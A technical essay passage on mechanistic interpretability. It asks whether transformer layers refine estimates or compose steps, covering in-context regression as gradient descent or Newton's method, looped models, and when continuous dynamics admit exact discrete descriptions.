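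This favors refinement over a strict chain in which every layer needs the one before. It provides little evidence about composition between distant layers, because swapping layers 10 and 11 leaves both before layer 20. GPT-2's training also included dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Lad's group proposed four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the final prediction. Each stage would use the results of the one before, while the layers within a stage could mostly do refinement. They describe their evidence as tentative and the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

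A large drop in performance after deleting layers doesn't prove that the network lost an intermediate result, because later layers may fail on inputs of an unfamiliar size or distribution. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) separates these effects in a recursive language model, which reuses the same layers several times. Stopping after the first of eight steps raised the loss by 1.43 nats (a unit of prediction error). Repeating the first step instead of stopping removed 48% of that increase. Using more of the distinct steps within the first block made almost no difference, while running the second block after the first accounted for 0.78 nats. This pattern resembles composition between two blocks with little useful refinement inside them, although the model was undertrained. The main effects ranked in the same order in a second checkpoint.

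### A few essential layers

A model can tolerate the removal of a layer on average and still have a few layers that some tasks require. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers and scored the models in more than one way. When the models only had to rank given answers to multiple-choice questions, removing a layer did little harm unless it was one of the earliest. When they had to write out an answer, removing a middle or late layer substantially reduced performance.

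Small errors add up in a written solution. If a deletion leaves each token with a 95% chance of being correct, and any wrong token ruins a 100-token solution, only about 0.6% of solutions are correct. Gradual damage to each prediction can therefore look like the loss of an essential step.

The damage from removing a layer varies widely between layers, which compounding errors don't explain. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused especially large drops, and the worst single deletions lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Within layer 35, removing certain single attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others had little or no effect. Layer 35 is the last layer, so those heads may control how the model writes its output instead of how it reasons. Layers 6 and 23 are better candidates for essential intermediate steps.

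*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that deficits in reasoning and arithmetic persist after layer removal, even after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training. If the removed layers had only refined predictions, one might expect the remaining layers to learn to compensate. But the deficits could also persist because the smaller model lacks capacity, so this is only moderate evidence for composition.

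A summary such as the depth score can hide an essential layer. If layers 1 to 40 each have an effect of 1, the score is 20.5. If hard problems also need layer 60, and it too has an effect of 1, the score rises only to 21.5. Csordás's group partly guarded against this by recording the largest effect across tokens and prompts when they skipped layers, but they used only a few grade-school problems, so they would miss a layer that matters only for other tasks.

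The experiments so far support the view that later tokens depend mostly on what earlier layers compute, while many late layers adjust only the current prediction. They don't establish that the early layers compose or that every late layer refines. A more direct test would remove the same layer on two sets of problems that are equally hard for the intact model, only one of which requires a particular intermediate result. If the layer computes that result, accuracy should fall sharply on the set that requires it and stay about the same on the other. If the layer performs a general refinement step, accuracy should fall by similar amounts on both.

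## Iterative algorithms carried out layer by layer

When a network's layers refine an estimate, each layer may be carrying out one step of a numerical method, such as Newton's method for the square root of 2. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The usual test task is linear regression, where the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs and the model must predict the output for a new input.

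### One optimization step per layer

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. The rule is y = wx with w = 2. Gradient descent can find w by starting at 0 and repeatedly changing it by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i

where N is the number of pairs and η sets the step size. With η = 0.2, the first three steps give 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

An attention layer can take such a step without storing w, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Starting from w = 0, one step changes the prediction for a new input x by

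(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i x)

Attention computes sums of this kind. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by the comparisons. Here the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, the prediction for w = 1. The same layer also replaces the outputs 2 and 4 with 1 and 2, the parts that w = 1 leaves unexplained. A second identical layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to 6.

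This construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. The construction shows only what a layer could compute, so von Oswald's group trained linear attention layers on random regression tasks and compared them with it. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, the average of the trained and constructed weights worked as well as either set. This is strong evidence that a single trained layer carries out a step of gradient descent, because it concerns the weights as well as the outputs.

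Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched a variant that von Oswald's group called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs at each step, especially in the directions in which they vary most. This evens out the variation across directions, so one step size suits them all. For a five-layer network, the group had to tune two GD++ parameters per layer to get a match, and averaging the weights now increased the loss. The predictions still matched closely, but the evidence about the mechanism is weaker.

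In another experiment, where inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, a two-layer network performed like one step of gradient descent instead of two. Its first layer seemed to join each input to its output, and the second took the step. So even a network that carries out gradient descent may need one layer to combine tokens before another can do any refinement.

### Convergence speed as a signature

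Other methods approach the same answer at different speeds. A version of Newton's method for regression estimates the inverse of S = Σ x_i², which is 5 in the example. It improves its estimate M by

M → 2M − S M²

and multiplies the result by Σ x_i y_i, here 10, to get w. With several input dimensions, S and M are matrices. If M starts at 0.1, both methods begin with an estimate of 1 for w. The table gives each error as a share of the correct value, 2.

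| Estimate | Gradient descent | Error | Newton's method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.0625 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 1.992 | 0.0039 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares it. The first five Newton estimates are therefore as accurate as the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th estimates from gradient descent. If each layer of a network performs a fixed number of Newton steps, the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network's accuracy should grow exponentially with depth.

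In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer trained on regression with 20-dimensional inputs. They trained a new readout for every layer and found how many steps of each method produced errors that most closely resembled the layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton steps than the layer before. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

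Another test made the problem harder for gradient descent by using inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton steps. A 12-layer network can't take 2,000 steps at one per layer, so this result rules out plain gradient descent for this model.

The match doesn't establish that the transformer uses Newton's method. Three Newton steps raise the error to the eighth power, so any method that did this in one step would look the same. Fu's group found a similar match with BFGS, another method that uses the curvature of the loss, and claimed only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method, so their disagreement with von Oswald's group is smaller than the methods' names suggest.

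An intervention could distinguish methods that convergence speed can't. Suppose both outputs in the prompt double after the third estimate, so that the correct w becomes 4. Newton's estimate of 1/5 depends only on the inputs and is still accurate, so the next answer is 3.98. Gradient descent continues from 1.75 and reaches only 2.875.

A third possibility is that the network computes 10 and 5 and divides them. This closed-form solution is composition, because neither number is an estimate of w. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that on simple linear regression, a trained transformer with linear attention mainly learns this calculation rather than the steps of gradient descent. But linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it has to approximate the division, and the Newton rule above is one way to do that. A network could therefore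 compose the solution from the two sums and still carry out the division by refinement.

"Refinement" thus refers to a class of algorithms. Someone who says that a network refines its answer still has to specify what quantity it estimates and what rule it uses to improve the estimate.

### Pretrained language models

The networks in these experiments learned only from regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that the results probably don't carry over to language models.

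One of their objections is that the construction by von Oswald's group would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices of LLaMA-7B to be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak because a change of coordinates can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero numbers without changing what the network computes.

Their argument from order is better. The sums in gradient descent don't depend on the order of the examples, but language models' answers do. With eight examples from a news classification task, LLaMA-7B was much more sensitive to their order than gradient descent was, and also more sensitive than SGD and Adam, two variants that can depend on order. Shen's group did not test Newton's method, but the argument applies to it too, because S and Σ x_i y_i are sums over all the examples. The argument refutes only an exact match, since a model could still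 approximate one of these methods and add errors that depend on position.

Shen's group also fine-tuned the model on the examples by gradient descent and compared its list of most likely next tokens with the list it produced when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the lists for two orderings of the same prompt. This counts against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning. But the hypothesis of von Oswald's group concerns a small regression model implicit in the activations, and Shen's group could only guess which weights might correspond to it. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

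Later theoretical work has mostly expanded what is known about what transformers can do in principle. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix, and that transformers can approximate similar methods for logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. Such proofs don't establish which method a language model learns from text.

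### Fixed points and cycles in looped models

In a looped or recurrent-depth model, the same block of layers runs several times, so the network repeats one rule. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) shows that a looped layer of linear attention can take one step of gradient descent per loop, but its guarantee for trained models weakens with each extra loop. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) removes this limitation and proves that a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the input dimension can make the loss very small.

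In the gradient descent example, each step replaces w with 0.5w + 1, and the estimates approach the fixed point 2, which the rule leaves unchanged. The 1 comes from the examples in the prompt. If the rule did not add it again at every step, w would shrink to zero whatever the prompt contained. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.5, w would grow by 1 at every step and never settle.

In looped language models, adding the prompt's representation again at each loop is called input injection. If the model is linear, each loop also multiplies the state by a matrix, and the state settles only if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor, is below 1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the hidden states of four models were from their values after 128 loops. The three models with input injection (Huginn,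 Parcae and a version of Llama with added loops) settled quickly. A random walk also gets closer to its last state, but much more slowly. Ouro, which has no input injection, kept drifting.

In the models that settle, the state is nearly the same at the end of each loop, so it looks like a fixed point when measured once per loop. Within a loop, however, each layer in the block changes the state, so measuring after every layer shows a cycle.

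Within a loop, the layers go through stages much like those of an ordinary transformer. In Ouro's later loops, early layers first make the answer harder to read with the logit lens, and later layers make it readable again. In Huginn, classifiers trained on the hidden states became much more accurate over about ten loops and then leveled off. Huginn therefore seems to refine its estimate from loop to loop, though not every layer has to improve it.

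Running more loops than were used in training helps only some models. Blayney's group cites earlier results in which Huginn's performance stayed the same or improved, while Ouro's declined. To isolate the cause, they trained small Parcae models with at most 16 loops and fixed the spectral radius of the linear part at different values. With a radius of 0.25, the model's predictions remained stable for up to 128 loops, but with a radius of 1, the hidden state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

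Whether a model works by refinement can depend on its training as well as its architecture. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 25% when gradients had gone through all five loops in training, but by at most 2% when they had gone through only the last two. The second method trains the last two loops to improve whatever state they receive, which is close to a definition of refinement.

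Huang's group also tested whether later tokens need the intermediate states of earlier ones. They let later tokens attend only to the results of the final loop. This raised perplexity by 21% in the five-loop model with full gradients and by at most 3% in the one with truncated gradients. In the truncated-gradient model, the intermediate states hold little that later tokens can't get from the final state. The full-gradient model may use intermediate results, or it may fail on combinations of states that didn't occur in training.

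Researchers still disagree on whether looped models should settle to a fixed point. Huang's group favors this because it saves computation, while other designers use a small, preset number of loops. Blayney's group leaves open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### Loops that compose

A loop can also repeat a rule without refining anything. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang and Hu (2026) trained looped transformers to combine long sequences of operations, such as successive rearrangements of a few objects. The models solved a fixed number of positions per loop, roughly the length of the training sequences divided by the number of loops used in training, so a model trained on 16 positions with eight loops would solve about two per loop. Ordinary transformers instead learned to combine operations in parallel.

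Extra loops at test time let the looped models solve later positions that they had got wrong with fewer loops. Average accuracy would rise steadily as loops are added, as it would for gradient descent, but for a different reason. The looped model solves the positions in order, using the result for each position to solve the next.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) examined the intermediate results directly. The models read the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to follow them for a given number of hops from a starting node, a task in which the third node reached is not an approximation of the fourth. In most training runs, a block of two or four layers advanced about one node per loop if it had enough loops, while an eight-layer block with only four loops advanced several nodes per loop.

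They then copied hidden states at the answer's position from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three runs, copying the states after the second loop made the model always finish the other prompt's walk. The original starting node was still in the prompt, so a process that repeatedly corrected its answer to fit the prompt could have undone the change. Instead, the model continued from the copied node, as an algorithm that follows links would.

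Without weight sharing, the same layers did not have to work this way. A 32-layer network with separate weights failed at the learning rate that suited the looped model but solved the task in four of five runs at a lower one. In one of the successful networks, probes found only the starting node in the first 25 layers, and all the later nodes appeared between layers 26 and 30. This network and the looped model both gave correct answers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

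These models have at most about 26 million parameters and learned a single artificial task. An earlier study of Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, found little evidence that it carries out one reasoning step per loop. Sesodia's group suggests that the study may have missed such steps because it relied on the logit lens and similar readouts, which also failed to detect many intermediate nodes in the small models. The group also suggests that Huginn may be less likely to perform a fixed number of steps per loop because it was trained with a varying number of loops. Training probes on Huginn with problems whose intermediate answers are known would test the first explanation.

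## When a continuous system has an exact discrete description

In the looped models that follow links around a cycle, the hidden state is continuous, but a single discrete label, the current node, seems to determine what the next loop computes. There is an exact condition for when a continuous system has such a discrete description, and some systems provably don't meet it in any useful way.

### The closure condition

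Let F be the rule that turns a system's current state x into its next state. A coarse-graining τ gives every state a label, such as "positive" or "node 7", and the states that share a label form a cell. The labels follow a rule of their own if there is a G such that

τ(F(x)) = G(τ(x))

for every state x. This is the closure condition. One can run the system for a step and then read the label, or read the label first and then apply G, and the result must be the same. Two states in the same cell must therefore always move to the same cell. To refute closure for a given τ, it is enough to find one pair of states that share a label now but not after the next step.

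If the system receives an input at each step, G may also use that input. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own F, so τ and G may differ from layer to layer. For a flow, F gives the state after a chosen amount of time.

### Descriptions that always exist

Every system satisfies closure for some τ. If all states form a single cell, G maps that cell to itself. If every state has its own cell, G is F with the states relabeled. Neither description explains anything, because the first omits everything about the system and the second keeps every detail.

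A network running on a computer has an exact description with finitely many states. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers in bfloat16 takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and a table could list what each layer does to each of them. The table would be too large to write down and no simpler than the network.

Another description that always exists groups hidden states by the answer they lead to. For a network that answers yes or no, it labels each hidden state at every layer with the answer the remaining layers will produce from it. The label never changes from one layer to the next, so closure holds exactly. But this description contains only one operation, from the input to the answer, and leaves out how the network finds the answer.

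In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives requirements that exclude this case. An algorithmic description has to match states of the system to values of variables, and movements between those states to operations. To be useful, it also needs a sequence of operations, so a formula that gives the output from the input is not enough.

Brette also distinguishes a system that an algorithm can simulate from one that implements the algorithm. Neuroscientists often model neurons with differential equations and solve them on a computer in small time steps. The equations contain no time step, and different algorithms can simulate the same model. For example, if a capacitor discharges according to dV/dt = −V, one can calculate its voltage with four Euler steps, with a hundred, or with a table of exponentials, but the capacitor carries out none of these procedures.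 In a simulation, the numbers in the computer stand for states of the capacitor. For the capacitor to implement an algorithm, its states would have to stand for the algorithm's variables, and their changes would have to satisfy closure.

Brette suspects that brains rarely meet these requirements, because an algorithm seems to need signals that flow in one direction and brains are full of feedback. A transformer has no feedback while it computes a single token, so the objection doesn't apply there. Systems with feedback can also meet the requirements, since the circuits that store bits in a computer are feedback loops.

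### A flow that stores a bit

The equation

dx/dt = x − x³

describes a simple continuous system with a memory. The state x rests at −1, 0 and 1. From any positive starting point it approaches 1, and from any negative one it approaches −1. Starting from 0.1, it reaches 0.26 after one unit of time, 0.90 after three and 0.998 after five. It can't cross zero, because a state at zero stays there and two paths of a flow on a line never meet. The sign of x therefore satisfies closure, with a G that leaves the sign unchanged.

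Small disturbances die out. A state pushed from 1 to 0.7 recovers to 0.94 after one unit of time and to 0.99 after two. Only a push past zero changes the stored bit. The system is both a continuous refinement, because x keeps approaching its final value, and a one-bit memory.

The boundary between the cells has to be in the right place. If the labels were "below 0.5" and "above 0.5", the starting points 0.1 and 0.001 would share a label. After three units of time, 0.1 has become 0.90 and 0.001 has become 0.02, so the starting label doesn't determine the later one.

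Whether the sign carries any information also depends on where the system starts. If x is positive at the start of every run, the label "positive" is always right and stores nothing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same point with circular rows of cells that contain 0 or 1. Under one rule, a cell becomes 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbors' values is odd, and 0 otherwise. Each old value counts toward three new cells, so the number of ones stays odd or stays even, and this parity stores one bit. Under another rule, the sum includes only two cells. Each old value counts twice, so the number of ones is even after the first step whatever the row contained, and its parity stores nothing.

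### Two systems that no finite division fits

The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. If we label each number "left half" or "right half", the current label doesn't determine the next one. Both 0.1 and 0.3 lie in the left half, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is also in the left half, and 0.3 moves to 0.6, which is in the right half.

Smaller intervals don't help, because any division into finitely many intervals includes at least one of positive length, and repeated doubling stretches it until it covers the whole range. An interval of length 0.01 takes only seven steps. Closure requires the points that started in this interval to still share a label after those steps. Since they now cover the whole range, there can be only one label.

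An exact description needs infinite strings. Starting from 0.3, the state visits 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. Writing 0 for the left half and 1 for the right gives 010011. Continued forever, this string is the number's binary expansion, as *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) explains, and doubling deletes its first digit. If τ maps each number to its whole string, closure holds and G is the rule "delete the first symbol". But since each string belongs to a single number, this τ doesn't group any states together. *Symbolic Dynamics* (2001) points out that G is now trivial and all the structure of the problem is in the set of strings. The first ten digits predict the half for the present step and the next nine, but give no information about the step after that.

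A simulation of this system can be badly wrong. In bfloat16, a number between 1/2 and 1 has at most eight binary digits, so repeated doubling turns it into 0 within eight steps. In exact arithmetic, almost no starting point ever reaches 0.

The other system is a point on a circle that advances by the same fraction α of a full turn at every step. If α is 1/4, the four quarters of the circle satisfy closure, and the point moves through them in a fixed cycle. If α is irrational, no finite division into two or more intervals satisfies it. Suppose a division into k intervals did, so that each interval moved into a single interval. The k moved intervals would still cover the whole circle, so they would have to fill all k original ones, which is possible only if each moves exactly onto one of the originals. Boundaries would therefore move onto boundaries. Because there are only finitely many boundaries,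 each would eventually return to where it started, after a whole number of turns in a whole number of steps, and α would be rational.

A division can still predict well over a limited number of steps. If α is about 0.2501, a point that starts in the middle of a quarter drifts by about 0.0001 of a turn per step relative to the fixed cycle, so the cycle predicts its quarter correctly for about 1,250 steps. That is far more steps than any of the models discussed so far has layers.

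### Noise margins

Engineers design digital circuits so that a discrete description holds despite noise. In TTL, a standard for 5-volt chips, a gate must output at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate must accept 0.8 volts or less as a 0 and 2.0 volts or more as a 1. The 0.4-volt difference on each side is the noise margin. If noise raises a 0 from 0.4 to 0.7 volts on the way to the next gate, that gate still reads a 0, and its output is again within the stricter limits.

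Noise therefore doesn't accumulate. If every connection in a chain of a hundred gates adds 0.3 volts of noise, each gate removes it before the next connection adds more. In a chain of a hundred amplifiers that only copy their input, independent errors of this size would typically add up to about 3 volts. Voltages between 0.8 and 2.0 volts have no label, but this doesn't matter as long as they don't occur when a gate reads its input, because closure only has to hold for the states the system visits at those moments.

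The description is robust when states within a cell move closer together and different cells stay apart. Suppose each step halves a state's distance from the center of its cell and noise then adds at most d. The distance never grows beyond d + d/2 + d/4 + …, which is 2d, so noise cannot push a state out of a cell that extends further than 2d from its center. Under the doubling rule, by contrast, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.512 in nine steps. Contraction is not enough if the cells do not stay apart. Under dh/dt = −h, for example, all states approach zero, and the system gradually loses whatever its starting point encoded.

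A circuit also has to change its bits when it should. Adding an input u to the earlier flow gives dx/dt = x − x³ + u. If the state is at −1, an input of 0.2 shifts it only to about −0.88, and it returns to −1 when the input ends. A constant input above about 0.385 removes the negative resting point, so the state moves to the positive side and stays there if the input lasts long enough. The appearance or disappearance of a resting point is a bifurcation. Jaeger's *From continuous dynamics to symbols* lists bifurcations among several ways discrete events can arise in neural activity, along with attractors (states or cycles that the system settles into) and the formation of boundaries between regions.

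How long a state takes to settle depends on where it starts. In the flow without an input, a state that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.9 after 3.0 units of time, but one that starts at 0.001 takes 7.6. A chip's clock leaves enough time for nearly all voltages to settle, but a network has a fixed number of layers, so a later layer may read a value that has not settled yet. We would need measurements to tell whether language models have separated states of this kind at all.

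### Where to put the boundaries

Symbolic dynamics divides a state space into cells and studies the resulting strings of labels. Some systems have a generating division, in which each infinite string belongs to exactly one state. The two halves are a generating division for the doubling rule. With such a division, the strings and the continuous states give fully equivalent accounts, and *Symbolic Dynamics* uses this to reject the opposition between computation and continuous dynamics in cognitive science. The equivalence doesn't provide an algorithm that a person could follow, because the symbols may determine the future only if one has infinitely many of them, as with the doubling rule.

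Generating divisions are also hard to find. According to *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* (beim Graben and Atmanspacher, 2004), mathematicians know them for only a few systems of the invertible type the paper covers. Other divisions can produce incompatible descriptions. In one of the paper's examples, the states are the points of a square, and no point ever moves. Dividing the square into left and right satisfies closure, and so does dividing it into top and bottom. Each description is exact, but neither can be translated into the other. So closure doesn't always single out one description as the right one.

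Spivey and Dale (2004), in *On the Continuity of Mind*, argue against turning mental activity into strings of symbols at all. In their example, someone waiting in a pub for a friend, Ken, sees a face that could be Ken's or Kevin's. For a few hundred milliseconds, the person's brain activity is partly consistent with both. Spivey and Dale think the mind spends most of its time in such intermediate states. They also find it unclear where the boundaries between symbols should go, or how a noisy brain could produce a perfectly repeatable symbol.

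A system that passes through intermediate states can still have a discrete description. In the flow that stores a bit, 0.1 is far from both 1 and −1, yet its sign already determines the outcome. In the model that Spivey and Dale use as an illustration, the interpretation that starts with the higher probability always wins, so the label "Ken is ahead" is enough to predict how the model settles. They point out that other models don't have this property, and that new information normally arrives before the brain settles. Their argument is stronger in those cases, particularly if the person starts to wave while the probability of "Ken" is still 0.6, because the wave might then depend on the exact probability.

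Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, studied how a system's apparent complexity depends on the observer's choice of labels. They imagined a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right or the left and writes down "r" or "l". If the wheel makes a tenth of a turn between checks, the observer writes five r's, then five l's, and so on. At half that speed, the runs are ten letters long. To recognize the sequences from wheels of all speeds, a program has to count the r's and compare them with the l's, much as it would match opening and closing brackets. This language is context-free, and no machine with a fixed number of states can recognize it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the program has to match three runs, and the language becomes context-sensitive, which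 is a more complex class.

Kolen and Pollack concluded that the complexity of a system's computation is not a property of the system alone. They considered the reply that the dot's angle and speed act as a stack, the kind of memory a program uses to match brackets, but rejected it because a stack lets a program add and remove symbols at will. Their example shows that one can't infer a mechanism from a record of symbols, but the closure condition leads to a conclusion that depends less on the observer. If the wheel turns by an irrational fraction of a full turn between checks, neither the two-region division nor the three-region division satisfies closure, so both grammars describe the observer's records but are not algorithms that the wheel carries out.

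### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state by the same rule each time. This makes it a natural place to look for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. An automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states. Around 1990, several groups trained recurrent networks on simple formal languages, sorted the hidden states into clusters of similar vectors, and recorded which cluster followed which.

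Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objected that this procedure groups states by the wrong criterion. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but nearby vectors can have very different futures. Kolen took a network with three state units that outputs A or B and followed 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps some produced A and others B, and after fifty they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A cluster of such points would seem to have several possible successors even though the network is deterministic, and making the clusters smaller would only delay the split.

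The example shows that recurrent networks can behave this way, but not that training on a simple language makes them do so. Some researchers responded by changing the networks, for instance by replacing the smooth activation function with a step function, which forces the states into separate groups as in a digital circuit. Kolen questioned whether this was useful, because efficient algorithms for learning such languages already existed. He accepted extracting an automaton from a network as an engineering method if the automaton was the goal and the network was thrown away afterwards.

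Kolen thought clustering works better for networks without recurrence, because each layer keeps nearby states close together. That is only partly true of deep networks. A layer that doubles small differences keeps nearby states fairly close, but thirty such layers multiply a difference by about a billion.

Later methods were more successful. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with many states and merge those that appear equivalent. They extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple languages such as "all strings without three 0s in a row". Researchers already knew that each of these languages has a small automaton, so the result shows that the method works when a finite description exists, not that trained networks generally have one. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic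 Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extract machines from a network that predicts language. The transitions in these machines can have probabilities, so the method doesn't have to assign a single successor to each state.

Some trained networks provably recognize languages that no finite automaton can. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, notes that recurrent networks can reliably store an automaton's states as regions of their state space, but can also learn context-free and context-sensitive languages. Suppose every string is a run of a's followed by a run of b's. To check whether the two runs are equally long, a system can start with x = 1, halve x at every a, double it at every b, and test whether x is 1 at the end. After three a's x is 1/8, and after three b's it is 1 again. No finite automaton can do this for strings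 of every length. But x always equals 1/2^n for some whole number n (negative if the b's outnumber the a's), so if τ maps x to n, G is the rule "add one at every a and subtract one at every b", which is an exact discrete description that anyone can follow. Failing to find a finite automaton therefore does not prove that a network has no algorithm.

### Closure with probabilities

Many systems are noisy, so no label determines the next one with certainty. Rosas and colleagues extend closure to such systems. They call a coarse description informationally closed if

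I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here X is the detailed process, Z is the sequence of labels, and I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowing the details must not improve predictions of the labels. The two halves under the doubling rule fail this test completely. If the starting point is uniformly random, the sequence of halves looks like fair coin tosses. The halves visited so far therefore give zero bits about the next one, while the exact value of x gives one bit.

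A gas in two connected chambers passes the test. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the next molecule to move comes from the left with probability 3/4, whichever molecules those 30 are. The current number on the left is therefore all one needs to predict later numbers on the left as well as possible.

Rosas's group also defines causal closure, which holds if every difference in the details that affects future labels also appears in the labels themselves, and proves it equivalent to informational closure. A third property, computational closure, holds if merging states of the smallest machine that predicts X as well as possible gives the corresponding machine for Z. When the label depends only on the current state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

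Comparing these machines helps identify trivial descriptions. A part of a system that is pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing predicts it. Its smallest machine has a single state, like the machine for a description that puts all states into one cell, so Rosas's group counts it as trivial. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, it remains unclear how these kinds of closure relate to the idea that a higher level should bring something new.

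The example closest to neural networks is a Hopfield network, in which each neuron is on or off and the connections store a few patterns. The overlap with a stored pattern measures how similar the current activity is to it, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. The input to each neuron depends only on the overlaps, so they determine the probabilities for the next state. A network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns has 2^1,000 states, but the five overlaps are enough to predict how they will change. Rosas's group compares this to Marr's distinction between levels. Each overlap can take about a thousand values between −1 and 1, so the overlaps are not like the digits of a computer. A higher-level description can therefore be exact and far simpler than the network without being discrete in any interesting sense.

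The theorems assume that states are discrete and that their statistics don't change over time. An ordinary transformer violates the second assumption because its layers all differ, though a looped model comes closer to meeting it. Rosas's group also acknowledges that estimating the machines for large systems is difficult. The group's notion of causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if researchers observe the whole system. They can do this with an artificial network, and can also intervene on it directly.

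### Refinement towards a continuous answer

None of these theorems guarantees that a refining network has an informative discrete description, and a simple example proves that there can't be a general guarantee. Suppose each step moves an estimate w halfway towards the correct answer c:

w → (w + c)/2

With c = 2, this is the rule w → 0.5w + 1 from the regression example. If the correct answer c can be any number, then even when G can use its exact value, closure fails for every division of the number line into finitely many intervals, as long as there are at least two. When c lies just above a boundary, an estimate just below the boundary crosses it in one step, but a lower estimate in the same interval doesn't. With a boundary at 1 and c = 1.2, for example, 0.9 moves to 1.05 but 0.1 moves only to 0.65.

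Labels that describe the error satisfy closure. Let the label be the integer n for which 2^n ≤ error < 2^(n+1). Each step halves the error, so n falls by one. Starting from w = 0 with c = 2, the errors are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the labels are 1, 0, −1 and −2. But assigning these labels requires knowing the correct answer, and they give only the estimate's accuracy, not its value.

The rule for w is an algorithm with one continuous variable. If a hidden state of 4,096 numbers contains w and the other numbers don't affect how w changes, grouping all states with the same w satisfies closure and gives a much simpler description of the network. But refinement doesn't guarantee closure either. Suppose another part of the hidden state, v, sets the step size, so that w moves by v(c − w). With w = 0 and c = 2, the next estimate is 1 if v is 0.5 and 1.8 if v is 0.9. Both are closer to c, but w alone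 no longer determines its next value. A complete description has to include v and whatever changes v, which in the worst case is the entire hidden state.

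## Whether internal states behave as discrete values or as points on a continuum

Digital circuits have noise margins, so a small change in voltage doesn't change the bit that is read. Researchers can test whether a neural network's hidden state has similar margins by pushing it further and further and measuring how much the output changes. If the state stands for one of a few discrete values, the output should barely change until the state crosses a boundary, then change sharply. If the exact position of the state matters, the output should change roughly in proportion to the push.

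The flow dx/dt = x − x³, which stores a bit in the sign of x, produces the discrete pattern. If x starts 40% of the way from −1 to 1, it is only 1.4% of the way after three units of time. If it starts 60% of the way, it is 98.6% of the way after the same time. Under dh/dt = −h, by contrast, a state that starts 40% of the way from one state to another stays 40% of the way between them as all three move. A plot of final x against starting x for the first flow has flat parts, which researchers call activation plateaus.

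### Plateaus in language models

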